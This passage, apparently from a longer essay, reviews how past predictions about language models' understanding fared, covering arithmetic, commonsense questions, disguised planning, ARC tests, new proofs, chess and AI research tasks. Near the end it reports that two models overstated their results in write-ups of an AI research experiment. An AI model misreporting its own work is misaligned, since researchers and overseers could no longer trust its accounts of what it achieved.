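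Other studies have had mixed results. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can build a representation from examples in a prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Treutlein and others in which language models pieced together a fact from scattered hints in their training data and applied it to new tasks, which a system that only retrieved text could not do.

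AI systems trained to act can also perform well with a poor internal model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn to balance a pole or swing up a pendulum. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one such agent that had learned the task directly and let it plan with its forecasts alone, its reward on these two tasks fell sharply. This doesn't contradict the theorems about agents and world models, because those theorems apply only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.

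The inductive bias probe doesn't require retraining, because a model can also learn from examples in its prompt. Researchers could invent a small world that no text describes, show a current language model a few dozen labelled sequences from it, and ask for the labels of others. They would have to choose examples that fit both the true states and a simpler rule, such as the frog's last call, and then check whether the model's answers follow the states or the rule.

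## How past predictions about language models turned out

In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and looked at five continuations. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five) and the fifth changed the subject. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. The claim about pure LMs was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition right after seeing solved examples in its prompt.

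Someone whose forecast fails can change the theory behind it, the test, or the meaning of "understand". Each change can be fair, though opponents tend to call all of them moving the goalposts. A revised theory is an improvement if it rules out results that the old one allowed. A new test is reasonable if the old one had a fault that its designers would have admitted before they saw the result. A new meaning does no harm if its supporters announce it, apply it to people too, and stop citing failures that mattered only under the old meaning. For example, GPT-3's success at arithmetic doesn't refute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, because no arithmetic result could. But someone who now relies on that definition alone can't also cite GPT-2's failures at arithmetic as evidence.

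### Questions that earlier models failed

Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 what someone with only sticks should do about a bear. One reply was to punch the bear and run to the store. They thought GPT-2 failed because it didn't know what the words meant. Current chatbots give sensible advice. Julian Michael argued in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that such scenarios were "illustrative, not diagnostic". If he is right, neither GPT-2's bad answers nor current chatbots' good ones are evidence about whether Bender and Koller were correct.

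In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Davis used a larger set of questions to argue that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". Given a story in which a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. He tried six of the questions GPT-3 had failed on a newer version of the model, which got four right.

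Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They reran the whole set, and the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. GPT-3 now answered that six frogs minus two plus three made five, though it had got that question right in 2020. The objection is correct, but the small rise depends on strict grading by the two sceptics. They marked one answer, about eating soup without a spoon, wrong only because it suggested asking for a fork if the restaurant had no spoons.

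A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the Marcus questions its author tried. By then the questions were well known, so there is a serious possibility that they were in GPT-4's training data. But GPT-4 did just as well when one reader reworded a couple of them, and another reader pointed out that the web pages contained GPT-3's wrong answers. Alexander's forecast came true for these questions, but this doesn't show that size was the reason, because GPT-4 also had further training that the original GPT-3 lacked.

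Marcus replied that outsiders had "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". That is a fair complaint about secret training data, but in making it he also concedes that he couldn't use his theory to predict which questions GPT-4 would fail. Sceptics then looked for new questions. One commenter on the GPT-4 post defended this because the claim in dispute was that a model is as flexible as a person, and nobody has a complete list of what that flexibility includes. A new failure does count against that claim, but it doesn't support the separate claim that models can never answer such questions without some missing ingredient, because the earlier questions were supposed to show that too.

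Believers can change their standards too. Alexander describes Marcus as believing that a system with a model of the world would never make GPT-3's ridiculous mistakes. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander replies that people have world models only in a loose and messy sense. This may be right, but it makes "the model has a world model" a weaker claim than the one Marcus was denying.

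In *The Economist* in June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter reported asking GPT-3 deliberately absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016, and Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless". *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) showed that GPT-3 could spot these questions after a warning that some would be nonsense. One commenter thought the warning made the task much easier, because a crude rule could then flag any question that mixed unrelated subjects. Another commenter found that GPT-3 also rejected a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents. A few months later, readers reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without a warning. Hofstadter changed his theory, and in 2023 he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

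In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text explains this. Leopold Aschenbrenner noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year after the interview, GPT-4 could easily reason about such things. GPT-4's success doesn't show whether some text does explain them or whether a model can work out physical facts that no text states.

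In May 2024, Gizmodo reported, LeCun wrote that current language models were far below a cat and had nothing close to an internal model that would let them predict the consequences of their actions. This changes the test from answering a question in words to planning in the physical world, which suits the grounding account better. But LeCun himself had chosen the table example as something no text-trained model could learn, so the result should have lowered his confidence in the theory behind that prediction.

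### Disguised planning problems

Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, proposed that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they piece together answers from text they have partly memorized. His group tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a solver has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, lifting one block at a time. To make retrieval harder, the group changed the names of the actions and objects. This makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, which uses only the structure of the problem. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 ordinary problems, but only 12 of 600 when the names were random strings.

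The group tested o1 in 2024. According to The Decoder, o1 solved nearly all the small ordinary problems and made the first progress on disguised ones, but the group found these gains "not general or robust". The group also put o1 in a new category, large reasoning models.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran a much harder version of the earlier benchmark. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the original. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

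| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |

The retrieval theory correctly predicted that GPT-4.1 would fail completely with random strings and that R1 would do much worse, but it did not predict that Gemini would lose only 6% of its successes. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld. This doesn't explain its success, because it solved seven fewer problems both in those four domains (97, down from 104) and in the four it never recognised (134, down from 141).

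Gemini did worse than the best planning program on ordinary problems about planetary rovers. It solved 16 of 45, while the program solved 34, and Gemini used vastly more computing power. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel and colleagues, 2026) tested the separate skills that planning involves, such as listing the actions possible in a given situation. With a few exceptions, every model scored below 65%. A model that finds long valid plans must usually choose possible actions, so the two results are hard to compare without running the same models on both tests.

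The new category for o1 is a legitimate change of theory if it comes with predictions. For example, some results could contradict the claim that models trained only to predict text fail at disguised planning, while models trained to reason can succeed. But Kambhampati also argues in his article that even if training on planning problems made a model better at them, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval. No result could contradict this argument, and anyone who applies it to every improvement has given up the forecast that made the disguise a good test.

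### Forecasts that errors would disappear

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that within about two years the problem of models making things up would be in "a much, much better place" and people would no longer be talking about it. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, wrote the same year that such errors would be "largely eliminated by 2025".

In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test of seven chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT and one in four for Microsoft's Copilot. Voting rules change, so some of these answers were probably outdated rather than invented. Without the same test from 2023, we can't say how much the models have improved. But most people wouldn't say errors were "largely eliminated" at a rate of one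 in ten.

Neither man said what rate of error would count as success, so each could defend the forecast by redefining success. A sceptic who doesn't say in advance which problems are "near the training data" makes the same mistake. The best model of November 2026 made mistakes even on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*.

### The ARC tests

Most of these questions were examples that one model happened to get wrong. By contrast, the AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, not how many skills it has. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers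 kept only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Players lose points for using more actions than people typically need, so a player can win every game and still score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, although people have solved every game.

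| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The last two rows come from figures that Zvi Mowshowitz published in November 2026. The standard setup is the same for every company's models. According to OpenAI, it drops the oldest moves once the record gets too long and deletes a model's private reasoning after each action, so the model has to work out the game again from its remaining past moves and short notes. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises the record when it gets long. On the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

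Some of the early failures came from a demand unrelated to learning the games, since a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* replies that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what to write down, and now reports both scores. Reporting both is a good solution because the two setups test different things. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing the age of artificial general intelligence based on the higher score alone.

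ARC Prize had also predicted that models which solved a game would still need many more actions than people. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its prediction had failed. It also denied that the result showed general intelligence, having said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations.

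The memorization account can't explain success on unfamiliar games with hidden rules. The heuristics account can explain it only if the heuristics are general enough to discover how a new game works, in which case they are no longer narrow. Astra's notes are more direct evidence for the internal-model account. One note recorded a turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. Researchers could test whether Astra relies on these notes by changing a coordinate and checking whether its next move fits the altered position.

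### New proofs and algorithms

Mathematics provides stronger evidence against memorization, because a model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. This is the decades-old question of whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an unreleased model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

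In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

These results refute memorization as a general explanation of how the best models succeed. They also count against Kambhampati's retrieval theory, unless "approximate retrieval" includes combining known techniques into an argument that no mathematician had found. But then much human mathematics would be retrieval too, and the term would no longer distinguish the models from people.

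Kambhampati could point out that he allowed in his article that models could be useful sources of ideas if something else checked them, and that people and programs checked these proofs. But a checker only rejects bad arguments, and there are so many possible five-page arguments that a system guessing without regard to the mathematics would almost never produce a valid one. A better reply is that companies publish their successes. Without knowing how many problems a model attempted, we can't infer how reliable it is, or whether it understands the rest of mathematics equally well.

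The heuristics account is harder to refute this way, because a very large collection of partial rules might find some proofs and fail on similar problems. To test this, mathematicians could change an assumption in a problem that a model has solved and ask the model which steps of its proof still work. Proofs don't count against the grounding and experience accounts, since neither makes a prediction about them. Some supporters of those accounts made forecasts about text-trained systems, such as the one about three plus five, but the accounts don't imply those forecasts.

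### Failures that remain

Some models were still making illegal chess moves while others were settling open problems. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a July 2026 blog post signed "jonathan", discusses results from the benchmark ChessBench. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played at the level of a casual player (a rating of 1149) and lost up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move. Some other leading models lost about a third of their games this way.

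The post concludes that the models don't keep an accurate internal board. If a model makes 40 moves in a game, losing 8.5% of games to illegal moves means about one illegal move in 450. That is too few errors for a system that ignores the position but too many for one that reliably tracks it. We would expect this error rate from either good local rules or an internal board that sometimes goes wrong. Researchers found the second problem in the taxi network that lost track of its position.

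The post's main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of them. The improvement suggests that working out the legal moves was a major difficulty. But choosing from a list doesn't require an internal board, so the 27% of moves that failed even with the list must have another cause, such as writing moves in the wrong format. The same cause may explain some of the errors made without the list. Giving people the positions in the same written form would help, as would repeating the test with the models released since July.

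The clearest failed forecast about research ability came from a believer in language models. In the 2023 discussion of the GPT-4 post, this commenter expected GPT-5 to reach the level of an AI researcher and GPT-6 to surpass almost all of them. Another commenter offered to bet against it. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

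The commenter could fairly reply that the forecast was about systems with special practice in AI research, since the same discussion mentions this condition. The test is also hard, and most human researchers would fail to match the best recent method too. So the low scores are weak evidence that the models don't understand how training works. The overstated write-ups are more troubling, because a researcher who understands an experiment should know how well it went. But we would need to know whether the models misjudged their results or judged them correctly and reported them badly.

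Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it. To repeat the original test, Epoch AI would need another method that researchers discovered after the models' training ended.
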